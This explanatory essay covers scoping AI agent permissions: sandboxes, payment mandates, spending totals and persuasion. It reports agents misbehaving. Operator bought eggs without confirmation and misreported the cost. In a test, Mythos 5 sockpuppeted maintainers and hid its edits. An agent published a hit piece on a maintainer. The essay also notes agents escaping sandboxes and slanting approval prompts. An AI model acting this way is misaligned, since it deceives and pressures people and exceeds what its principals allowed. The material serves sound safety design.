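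The last row shows two approaches to fail-safe defaults. Running the command anyway lets a programmer keep working, but a user who misses the notice may believe that limits apply when they don't.

Codex has a similar pitfall. In its older settings, one switch gives commands network access and another turns on the filter. OpenAI explains that commands have unrestricted outbound access if only the first switch is on. The fail-safe default, which blocks every outside site until the user allows it, applies only if the user also turns on the second switch.

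In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the command and the hosts together. If the classifier approves, that command alone can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. Outside auto mode, a user can approve a host for the session or choose not to be asked again.

Claude Code saves that second choice as a rule for the web-fetching tool, and also lets sandboxed commands connect to every host in such rules. A user who let the agent fetch pages from a site may therefore have let its commands send data there too, which the user might not expect. The sandbox's list of hosts, however, does not restrict the web-fetching tool.

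OpenAI's policy for its own staff uses all three kinds of rule. It allows Codex to reach expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The default is therefore "ask", which seems sensible for the consultant too, provided that unfamiliar sites come up only a few times in a trip.

The two companies also limit the agent's ability to send passwords and keys. The cloud version of Codex uses these secrets to set up the computer and removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can neither leak nor use them. Claude Code offers masking, in which a command receives only a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real key when the request goes to an approved host. The consultant could use this to let a program sign in to the airline's booking system without holding the key. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, and on a Mac it does not work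 for keys stored in files.

### Why a shell comes close to full access

The shell is the program behind the command line. It takes a line of text and starts whatever program the line names, with the rights of the account it is running in. The operating system checks whether the consultant's account may open a file, but it cannot determine whether arranging a trip requires that file. On a typical laptop, the account can open the mail program's files, the client's documents and the browser's saved logins. Permission to run a shell therefore lets the agent do nearly anything the account can do, with a few exceptions such as actions that need an administrator's password or a code from the consultant's phone.

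Deno shows how easily this permission can undo the others. A program that runs in Deno starts with almost no access, and the user grants permissions with flags. The consultant's agent could run a small fare-search program with this command:

```
deno run --no-prompt --allow-net=airline.example:443 --allow-read=./trip search.ts
```

The program can contact the airline on one port and read the folder "trip". Deno refuses nearly everything else without prompting the user, but by default it lets programs load code from a short list of public libraries. Deno's developers say they trust that these libraries won't be used to leak data through web addresses.

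Suppose the consultant adds `--allow-run`, which lets the program start other programs. The manual warns that this "essentially invalidates the Deno security sandbox". Deno applies its permissions to the JavaScript code it runs, but a program started from that code sends its requests straight to the operating system. If the fare search starts curl, a program for fetching web pages, curl can contact any site, not only the airline's. Deno's *Security and permissions* advises users to treat `--allow-run` as equivalent to `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust a program.

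A user can name the programs to allow, as in `--allow-run=git`, but each one still runs with all the rights of the user's account. Deno's developers advise against allowing a shell, which can start any other program, or Deno itself, since the new copy could be started with every permission. They also warn against letting a Deno program write to a folder that contains a program it may start, because it could replace that program with other code and then run it outside Deno's restrictions.

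### Limits that started programs inherit

Codex and Claude Code rely on the operating system to enforce their limits, and it applies them to every program that a command starts. On Linux, for example, Claude Code runs each command in a separate network space whose only outside connection is through the proxy. If the command starts curl, then curl and any program it starts run in the same space and can reach only the approved hosts.

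In this design, each started program has at most the permissions of the program that started it. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions of the agent's command, *P*₁ that of a program it starts, and *P*₂ that of a program started in turn, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂.

With Deno's `--allow-run`, *P*₁ can instead be everything the account can do. Deno has safer options for code that can stay inside Deno. A program can hand part of its work to a *worker*, which runs with a smaller set of permissions, and can give up a permission it no longer needs, for instance after reading its settings.

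The limits a program inherits are only as strict as those on the program that started it. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the project folder and a temporary folder but can read almost every file on the computer, including files that contain passwords. Anthropic leaves it to users to list the files they want to protect.

Inheritance also stops some useful programs from working. Claude Code's documentation lists many that fail inside the sandbox, including Docker, most database programs and, on a Mac, programs that open other applications. The user can exempt a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access, so exempting Docker lets the agent do anything Docker can do. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt first, but if an earlier rule allows the command, the retry runs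 without one. Users who want a firm limit can disable these retries.

### Entries that amount to full control

Designers could instead divide an all-powerful permission into small pieces. The Linux administrator account, *root*, bypasses all the usual permission checks, but since version 2.2 Linux has divided root's powers into *capabilities* that an administrator can grant separately. The manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them. A program given CAP_SYS_TIME, for example, can set the clock but gains none of root's other powers.

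CAP_SYS_ADMIN is much broader. It covers dozens of operations, including attaching disks, renaming the computer and controlling many hardware drivers. According to the manual page, it can "plausibly be called 'the new root'". Kerrisk (2012) found in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* that 451 of the 1,167 capability checks in Linux 3.2 used this one capability. Its share, not counting drivers and code for most processor types, had grown from 16% when capabilities were introduced to about 30%.

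Kerrisk attributes the growth to a lack of coordination. Programmers who added a feature had little guidance on which capability to choose, and one whose name suggested system administration always looked like a safe choice. An entry called "manage account" or "other actions" in an agent's permission list could easily grow in the same way. Very narrow entries are also a problem because they give people a longer list to manage, and the manual page advises against creating capabilities with only one use. Linux later created separate capabilities for some of CAP_SYS_ADMIN's powers, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes them.

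Some capabilities with modest names also lead to full control. Brad Spengler's *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2011) argues that about half of the 35 capabilities that existed then were enough for an attacker to gain all of root's powers. Giving a program one of these capabilities instead of full root powers may still prevent accidents, and one reader who replied to Kerrisk used capabilities mainly for that purpose. Most overreach by an agent is probably closer to a mistake than to an attack. But an agent may try another route when software refuses a call, so a restriction that stops only accidents protects less against an agent than against an ordinary program.

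The consultant can check each permission on the agent's list as Spengler did, by asking whether someone with only that permission could obtain the rest. Running arbitrary commands, changing the agent's own settings and installing new tools clearly fail this check. Reading the mailbox may also fail, because anyone who can open its password-reset links can take over the consultant's accounts with other services.

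### Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and programs left running

An agent can hand part of its task to a *sub-agent*, another agent that it starts and instructs. In Claude Code, sub-agents run in the same process as the main session and use the same sandbox settings, so their commands face the same limits on files and hosts. A sub-agent therefore can't exceed the sandbox, but it may still have more access than it needs. For example, a sub-agent that compares hotels in Lisbon doesn't need the passport scan or the mailbox. Something like Deno's workers would suit it better, because the main agent could pass on only the ability to read hotel pages.

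Inheritance works differently for anything that software has to count. If the consultant sets a limit of €400 and the main agent passes a copy of it to three sub-agents, the four of them can spend €1,600 without any of them breaking its own limit. The limit has to apply to the total. If *B* is the budget, *s*₀ the main agent's spending and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the spending of its *n* sub-agents, the software should allow a payment only if afterwards

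*s*₀ + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ ≤ *B*.

This requires one shared counter outside all the agents. The counter should include the cost of running them, since every sub-agent uses a paid model. Supervision also adds to this cost. OpenAI notes, for example, that Codex's automatic reviewer makes extra model calls.

Background sessions need a separate check because Claude Code runs each one in its own process, and a session's commands run in the sandbox only if that session's settings turn it on. A consultant who turned on the sandbox for one session could wrongly assume that it also covers background sessions.

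A scheduled job may run when the consultant is asleep and cannot answer a prompt, and its permissions may have changed since the agent created it. The safest rule is to let the job do only what the consultant allowed both when the agent created it and when it runs. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of permissions at those two times, the job gets *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂. The job then loses any permission the consultant withdraws, and it does not gain permissions granted later for another task. An action under an "ask" rule should wait until the consultant answers.

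An agent can also start a program later without a scheduler, by changing a file that the computer runs automatically, for instance when someone opens a new command-line window. Permission to change such a file is therefore in effect permission to start a program. OpenAI warns that other tools or users outside the sandbox may run files the agent has written. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing many of the automatically run files in the project folder, as well as Claude Code's list of scheduled tasks.

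Programs can also keep running after the task ends. In Claude Code, approval of hosts for a single command lasts as long as the command runs, so a program that never finishes would keep its network access indefinitely. The software that runs the agent should record every program the agent starts, give each a time limit, and stop any still running when the task ends.

Neither a sandbox nor a list of running programs covers things the agent sets up with other companies. If it creates a rule in the consultant's mailbox that forwards messages about Lisbon to a travel agency, the email provider will keep forwarding them long after the trip. The agent could record each arrangement with an end date, but it might leave some out, so the consultant should look through the mailbox rules after the trip.

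### Scopes for the Lisbon agent

These scopes would let the agent arrange most of the trip:

| Power | Scope | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Allow, using stored results | Prices may be out of date |
| Read live pages | Allow the airline and three hotel-booking sites, and ask about any other site | A prompt for each small hotel with its own website |
| Submit forms | Ask, showing the site and the contents | Some searches need approval too |
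| Send private data | Allow travel dates to airlines and hotels, ask about the passport number, never send the client's documents | The software may block harmless text that resembles a document |
| Accept connections or contact local devices | Never | The agent cannot print the boarding pass |
| Run commands | Allow in a sandbox with no network, using a copy of the trip folder | Programs cannot fetch new fares, and the consultant has to copy files |
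| Start sub-agents | Allow up to three, with access only to the approved hotel sites | The main agent has to pass on dates and preferences |
| Schedule jobs | Allow one fare check a day until Friday, which can only notify the consultant | A cheap seat may sell out before the consultant replies |

The rule about private data has to cover page addresses as well as forms. Otherwise, the agent could disclose the passport number by including it in the address of a page it only reads.

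A command line without network access is a compromise between an open shell and no shell. The agent can still write a program to compare forty fares it collected through the browser, but the program cannot send them anywhere. The consultant should check any program the agent has written before running it outside the sandbox, because there it would have the account's full access. If the agent needs a program that fetches fares, someone can write that program and limit its network access to the airline's site. A trial run would help set those limits, since Deno can log every permission a program tries to use, including those it is refused.

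If these scopes are too narrow, the consultant should probably start by approving more sites for reading. Each new site can receive whatever the agent puts in the web addresses it requests, and is another source of planted instructions. Connecting the command line to the open internet would weaken the other rules far more, because any program the agent wrote could then submit forms and send out the files in the trip folder without using the browser.

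## Spending money

The Lisbon agent also has the consultant's payment card, and shopping is becoming an ordinary job for agents. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard's head of product calls the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point". *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes payment companies racing to shape AI shopping while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money.

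Money is still the easiest resource to specify. It has a unit, so the consultant can set a limit in euros, and software can add up unrelated purchases. The bank keeps a ledger that the agent cannot edit. Payments can often also be reversed, for example through a refund or a card dispute.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes what happened. Fowler had signed in to some grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 without asking. A $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for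 delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert from his credit card app. Operator reported it afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI said that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was working on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask. At least part of that remedy still depends on the model recognising when to ask, whereas a spending limit enforced by the card company would not. The limit should be zero when the task is only a search. Even a $20 limit would have stopped this order if it applied to the final total, but not if it applied only to the price of the eggs, which was under $20.

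### Four ways to spend

The eggs were a direct purchase, in which the agent pays a fixed price once. An agent can also spend by making commitments that are billed later, using metered services, or giving up something the principal already owns.

Subscriptions and contracts are the usual commitments. Operator handled two rather well. It declined an Instacart membership during the egg order, and when Fowler asked it for a cheaper internet plan, it noticed in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Suppose a travel service offers the consultant a free month, followed by a year at €30 a month with no right to cancel. Because €0 is due at checkout, a limit on the purchase price wouldn't block the sign-up, although the consultant would then owe €360. The software should count every payment the consultant can no longer avoid. For a subscription that the consultant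 can cancel at any time, a sensible figure is the cost up to its next scheduled review.

The cost of a metered service, such as cloud computing or calls to an AI model, depends on how much the agent uses, and usage reports can arrive late. If a rented computer costs €4 an hour and the provider reports usage six hours late, the agent may have spent €24 more than the meter shows. With a budget of €100, the software has to stop the computer when the meter reaches €76. For a budget *B*, an hourly cost *r* and a delay of *d* hours, the cut-off is *B* − *rd*. An agent that rents ten such computers could spend €240 before the first report arrives, so the permission should also limit how many it can rent at once.

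The agent may give up something already owned without making a payment, for example by missing a refund deadline, using up loyalty points or cancelling a booking made at an old, low price. Suppose the consultant has a refundable hotel room for €300, and the agent replaces it with a non-refundable one for €280. The ledger shows a saving of €20. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the client will cancel the meeting, the refundable room costs €270 on average, while the other still costs €280. The switch saves money on average only if the chance of cancellation is below about 7%.

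### Limits and running totals

A permission to buy the flight could include these limits:

| Limit | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | One airline, identified by a fixed ID | A lookalike site takes the payment |
| Item | One return ticket, out on 9 March and back on 12 March | The agent books the wrong week |
| Amount per purchase | €400, including fees and extras | A cheap fare grows at checkout |
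| Total | €900 for the whole trip | Small purchases add up |
| Expiry | Friday at midnight | The agent buys after plans have changed |
| Refundability | At most €100 lost if the meeting is cancelled | The consultant loses the whole fare |

A limit on each purchase does little without a running total. Under a $50 limit, an agent can make ten purchases of $45 and spend $450 without ever breaking the rule. If the permission also has a total of $100, the second purchase brings spending to $90, and the software refuses the third because it would bring spending to $135. For a new purchase of amount *a*, a per-purchase limit *L*, past spending *S* and a budget *B*, the conditions are

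*a* ≤ *L* and *S* + *a* ≤ *B*.

The $12 travel insurance and $25 lounge pass in Yan's study would each fall under the $50 limit, so only the limit on total spending would restrain an agent that kept adding such extras.

A spending limit has to cover the right period and all payees combined. With a budget of $100 per calendar month, an agent can spend $100 on 31 March and another $100 the next day. A budget for any 30 consecutive days prevents this. Separate budgets for each payee add up, so an agent with $100 for each of five approved hotels can spend $500. Dakota, which sells payment software, guards against this by requiring an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments whenever a customer adds a payee to a rule with separate budgets.

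Sub-agents need one shared spending total so that they cannot each spend the whole budget, but even a shared total can fail if two of them pay at the same moment. Suppose the budget is $100, past spending is $45, and two sub-agents each want to spend $45. Both read the total, calculate that they would reach $90, and pay, which brings spending to $135. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money in the same step as the check. The first reservation raises the total to $90, so the second request is refused. If the first payment fails, the software releases the reservation.

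Lost messages can also make the total wrong. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled four protocols and searched for sequences of permitted steps that led to a bad result. In a draft part of the Machine Payments Protocol, one of the four, a seller's server adds a charge to the running total before it replies. If the reply gets lost and the agent's software repeats the request, the server can count the same purchase twice. In another case, which they reproduced in a test, the payment went through but the delivery failed, and a simple retry led to a second payment. If each purchase has its own ID, the seller can recognise a repeated request and finish the original purchase without charging again.

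### Buying a flight through AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, puts many of these limits into signed records called mandates. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a *payment mandate* covers the payment. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, meaning that it authorises one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps for a user who will not be present at the purchase. For the Lisbon flight they would be:

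1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the consultant's instruction.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the consultant both drafts. The consultant approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates name the agent's own digital key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. The consultant leaves. The agent finds a flight, and the airline sends back a signed checkout that states the ticket and the price.
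4. The agent fills in closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the airline's checkout, which ties them to that purchase.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies the card details. This company checks the signatures and the payment limits, and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the airline. The airline checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the ticket meets the limits the consultant signed.
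7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts from both.

The limits in the open payment mandate might look like this, in shortened form:

```
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "airline-1", "name": "Example Airline" } ] },
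  { "type": "payment.execution_date", "not_after": "2027-02-05T23:59:59Z" }
]
```

Like a Rich Authorization Request, this specifies an amount and a payee, but it can do so before the agent has found the flight. The maximum is in cents, so 40000 means €400. AP2's example budget appears to be in whole dollars, and a developer who confused the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high.

For repeated purchases, the consultant can add a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a cumulative budget. AP2 has no standard constraint for refundability. Its sample checkout includes the text "30-day returns", but no constraint checks it. Developers can define new constraints, so they could add one for refundability if merchants stated their refund terms in a form that software can read.

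When the user is present, the agent can find the flight, and the consultant can then approve the finished checkout directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process, since the user sees the purchase anyway.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Jiang and colleagues also modelled, builds on merchants' existing checkout systems. It uses payment tokens that expire and work only for a stated amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. Someone who stole the token for the consultant's flight could not spend it at another shop. But these limits don't show whether the consultant asked the agent to buy a flight or only to look for one.

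### How far the industry has got

In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that month that the alliance's payments group would develop AP2 further, together with a framework from Mastercard. In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on common standards for identifying agents that make purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

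Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they had to build their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. Another protocol, x402, lets a website answer a request with a price, and the agent's software then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. This protocol is already in heavy use. Jiang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, or about 29 a second. An agent that pays for every request could hardly stop for approval each time, so its owner has to rely on spending totals.

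### What the signatures leave open

AP2 can check whether the agent bought the right item only if someone has listed the right items. Its item limit compares ID codes, so the consultant would have to approve particular flights before the agent had found the cheapest. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. The software can enforce the $1,000 limit, but it can enforce "near the main stage" only if someone first lists the tickets that qualify. A merchant that is unsure can ask the user to return and confirm. If the consultant leaves out the item list and the airline does not ask, a €385 ticket for the wrong week passes every check. AP2's designers accept that agents will sometimes choose badly, and rely on the limits to cap the loss.

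The limits can be wrong too, because the agent drafts them. Aviv and colleagues show that misleading text from a merchant can make an agent propose a higher maximum than the user asked for, or leave out the restriction on payees. If the user approves the draft, every later signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the software never accept a merchant's text as a reason to raise a limit, and that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and point out any missing payee restriction.

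Reusing a mandate is another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, but the specification treats every agent as a potential attacker. The companies that handle the payment are therefore the better safeguard, yet AP2 permits but does not require them to reject overlapping purchases. Aviv and colleagues point out that several agents could use one authorisation at the same time. The current specification does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so a consultant with three sub-agents would need another way to keep a shared total.

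Software can also check a limit incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues found that if an approved payee's ID was blank, AP2's Python code compared names and websites instead, so it accepted a different merchant with the same name and website. This was one of 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies they found across the four protocols, ten of them in AP2. The researchers do not present these as proven flaws in live payment systems, where other checks might catch the errors.

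After an unwanted purchase, someone still has to decide who pays. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one but not buy it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the user's instruction. AP2's mandates could supply part of that link, but AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. However, Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting all the companies' records.

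### Losses that the ledger misses

If the agent books the wrong week, the airline may refund the €385, but the consultant will still miss the client's meeting. Buying something can also disclose private information. A pharmacy order may reveal an illness to everyone who sees the account, and a refund does not undo the disclosure. An agent that orders five suitcases and returns four has paid for only one, but the seller and the courier still had to handle the other four.

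Some cheap purchases give the agent new powers. A server that rents for €5 a month would be within nearly any spending limit, but it is outside the consultant's sandbox, so the agent could use it to run programs that the sandbox would block. The consultant should therefore put servers, phone numbers and new accounts under a never or ask rule, whatever they cost.

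## Messages and persuasion

A card company can refuse a payment above €400, but an email provider has no comparable way to refuse a message that is misleading or too persistent. Limits on where a message goes and which account sends it are still easy to write, because software can check both. Limiting how a message affects its reader is much harder.

### Drafting, sending, publishing and speaking for someone

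An unsent draft in the consultant's own mailbox affects nobody else, so "allow" is usually the right rule for writing one. A private message goes to people the agent has chosen, although any of them can forward it. Published text can reach anyone, and readers and search engines may copy it within minutes. A rule about email does not cover publishing through a website.

Speaking in the principal's name can happen in private or in public. If the agent writes "I accept the revised fee" from the consultant's own address, the client will reasonably conclude that the consultant has agreed. If the same sentence came from an address marked as an assistant's, the client might check first. A permission to send therefore needs to specify whose voice the agent may use. It can set limits on five things:

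- *Recipient*: exact addresses, since two people may share a name.
- *Audience*: the number of people who receive the message. One mailing-list address can reach 400 employees. As with spending, the limit needs a running total, or the agent could write to 200 people one by one.
- *Identity*: the account and the name, and whether the agent writes as the consultant or as an assistant.
- *Content*: for example, dates and arrival times, but no promises, apologies or acceptance of terms.
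- *Attached data*: files, and also the older messages that many email programs copy below a reply. A forwarded thread about dates could show the hotel what the client is paying.

Software can check recipients and accounts exactly, and can count people if it knows who is on each list. Limits on content require a person or a language model to judge what the text means. For the Lisbon trip, the consultant could let the agent send dates to three hotels from an assistant's address, have it ask before writing to the client, and never let it post in public.

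A sender can seldom recall a message, because the recipient's email provider already has a copy. In many email programs, "undo send" works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. Some workplace systems can withdraw an unread message from a colleague's mailbox, but not from a client's mailbox at another company. Even if they could, the client might already have read the message, and might not read or believe a correction. A countdown like the one Yan suggests could hold the agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, a delay that would rarely matter for a hotel booking.

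### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion here means changing what a person believes or does through communication. This broad definition includes telling the client when a flight lands. Four kinds are worth separating, because the consultant would want different rules for each.

| Kind | What the sender does | Example from the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives true and relevant facts without favouring a decision | "The flight lands at 14:20 on 9 March" |
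| Open persuasion | Gives honest reasons for a particular decision | "A morning meeting would leave time to visit the site" |
| Deceiving | Tries to create or maintain a false belief | "Only Tuesday is free", when the whole week is free |
| Pressuring | Makes it costly or tiresome to refuse | A fifth request in one day for the same meeting time |

Two tests help to identify the harmful kinds of message. A message may have been deceptive if the reader would abandon the resulting belief or decision on learning everything the sender knew. It applies pressure if refusing the sender's request leaves the reader worse off than if the sender had never written. The boundary between informing and open persuasion is less clear, because choosing which facts to include can already favour one decision.

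### A hotel, a clinic and a charity

Suppose the consultant is willing to pay €180 a night for a hotel room and the agent asks for a rate of €140. The hotel agrees, but would withdraw the discount if it knew the consultant would pay €180. The agent's request therefore looks deceptive under the first question, although the agent has said nothing false and each side in a negotiation expects the other to keep its limit private. Silence about the limit should not count as deception unless the agent also encourages a false belief.

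The statement "€140 is the most we can pay" encourages a false belief. Many negotiators consider such statements part of the game, and the consultant may want to permit them. The permission would have to be narrow, because an agent with general permission to bluff could also invent a rival offer. Under the second question, threatening a bad review is pressure, but saying that the consultant will otherwise stay elsewhere is not, because the hotel loses nothing it would have had without the email.

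A clinic's agent might remind a patient about an appointment on Thursday and mention the €30 charge for missing it. This is information, even with the mention of a charge, because the charge existed before the agent wrote. "Your doctor is worried about you" is deception if no doctor has looked at the patient's file. Six reminders in one day are pressure, even if the patient would benefit from going. A good purpose can justify a looser rule, though, so a clinic might reasonably allow three reminders where a shop should send one. True but alarming survival figures are harder to classify, because they could help one patient decide and frighten another too much to think clearly.

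A fundraising letter that tells a true story about one child and asks for €20 is open persuasion, even if it appeals to readers' feelings, because they know what the letter is for. But if the child's situation is rare and the letter implies that it is typical, the letter is deceptive even though every sentence is true. An offer to double every gift made before midnight is deceptive if the sponsor will pay the full amount anyway. Software that checks each sentence for accuracy would probably miss both problems.

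### Why permission rules miss persuasion

The consultant's list has no tool labelled "persuade". The agent uses the same email tool, with the same permission, to send a reminder or a threat. The log contains the recipient and the text, but software cannot measure the message's effect on the reader's mind. This effect can also build up over several messages that would each look harmless to a reviewer.

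An agent can also use persuasion to cause effects that it cannot cause directly. For example, if it cannot approve a payment, it can try to persuade someone who can. A complete list of the ways an agent could cause an effect would have to include everyone it can write to and everything those people can do.

### How well AI persuades

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants chatted with a model instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by an average of 11.76 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

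Chatting with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. An agent that is allowed to hold a conversation therefore has more power to persuade than one that can send only a single message, at least for political opinions. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift from chatting with GPT-4o remained.

Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models instructed to supply information shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Choosing a small model would not solve the problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model generate at least 12 candidate replies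 at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

People may change their opinion without acting on it, so a later study measured what they did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults on real petitions, about topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive chat of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, participants who had the persuasive chat also gave an average of £0.08 more of a small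 bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was the most effective of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. When the model could choose among all the strategies as it went along, signing rose by 23.7 points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. An agent could therefore change what people do without changing their opinions, and a reviewer looking for false claims or controversial arguments might find nothing wrong.

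These figures probably overstate what an unexpected email from an agent would achieve, because participants were paid and signing a petition takes little effort. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found an average effect of 0.203 scale points for chatbots and 0.135 for human advocates, but the comparison is uneven because the advocates appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds and could not respond to participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage for AI in written conversation, where AI and human persuaders work under more similar conditions.

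In the opinion and petition experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people, so the results show how well a model can persuade but not how often an agent will try to without being told.

### Invented supporters for a piece of code

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, ten of 122 test runs included actions against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

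In the most serious run, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press for approval. The Record reports that it timed the false endorsements to look like independent feedback. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

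AISI had switched off some of the model's safety filters for the test, so the incident is not evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do this. It does show that a loosely scoped permission can allow actions it was not meant for. AISI had granted internet access so that the agents could download tools, and the same access let them create accounts and write to strangers. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with safety training.

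In AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They put this evidence into the summary that the model uses to keep track of its earlier work. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Asking an agent whether an action is acceptable is therefore a weak check on whether it will take the action.

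In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models tested did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real setting. Anthropic's later models almost never attacked, but they more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

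### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

Another agent put pressure on a software maintainer in ordinary use. In February 2026 the agent, called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because, according to PC Gamer, only human contributors could work on that issue. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh considers the post, which is about 1,100 words long, defamatory.

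The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator had usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reactions to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

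Nobody can fully verify this version of events. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Part of his evidence is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. According to The Shamblog, the post appeared eight hours into that period.

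If the operator's account is accurate, the permissions explain much of what happened. The operator ran the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not anyone else. The agent's instructions prohibited being obnoxious or leaking private information, then added, "Everything else is fair game," which made "allow" the default. The operator also told the agent to blog frequently so that the operator could follow its work without reading messages from it. A private log would have served the same purpose without giving the agent a public platform. A narrower permission could have let it post technical notes freely but required approval for any post about a named person.

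The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed online. Even if someone had removed it, Shambaugh would still have had to deal with the readers who had already seen it.

### When the reader is the approver

An agent can also persuade the person who answers its permission prompts. The consultant would probably agree if the Lisbon agent asked, "Shall I secure the last good room near the client?", but might refuse the same booking if it were described as "Pay €640 for four nights, with no refund." The protection an ask rule provides therefore depends partly on how the agent describes the action.

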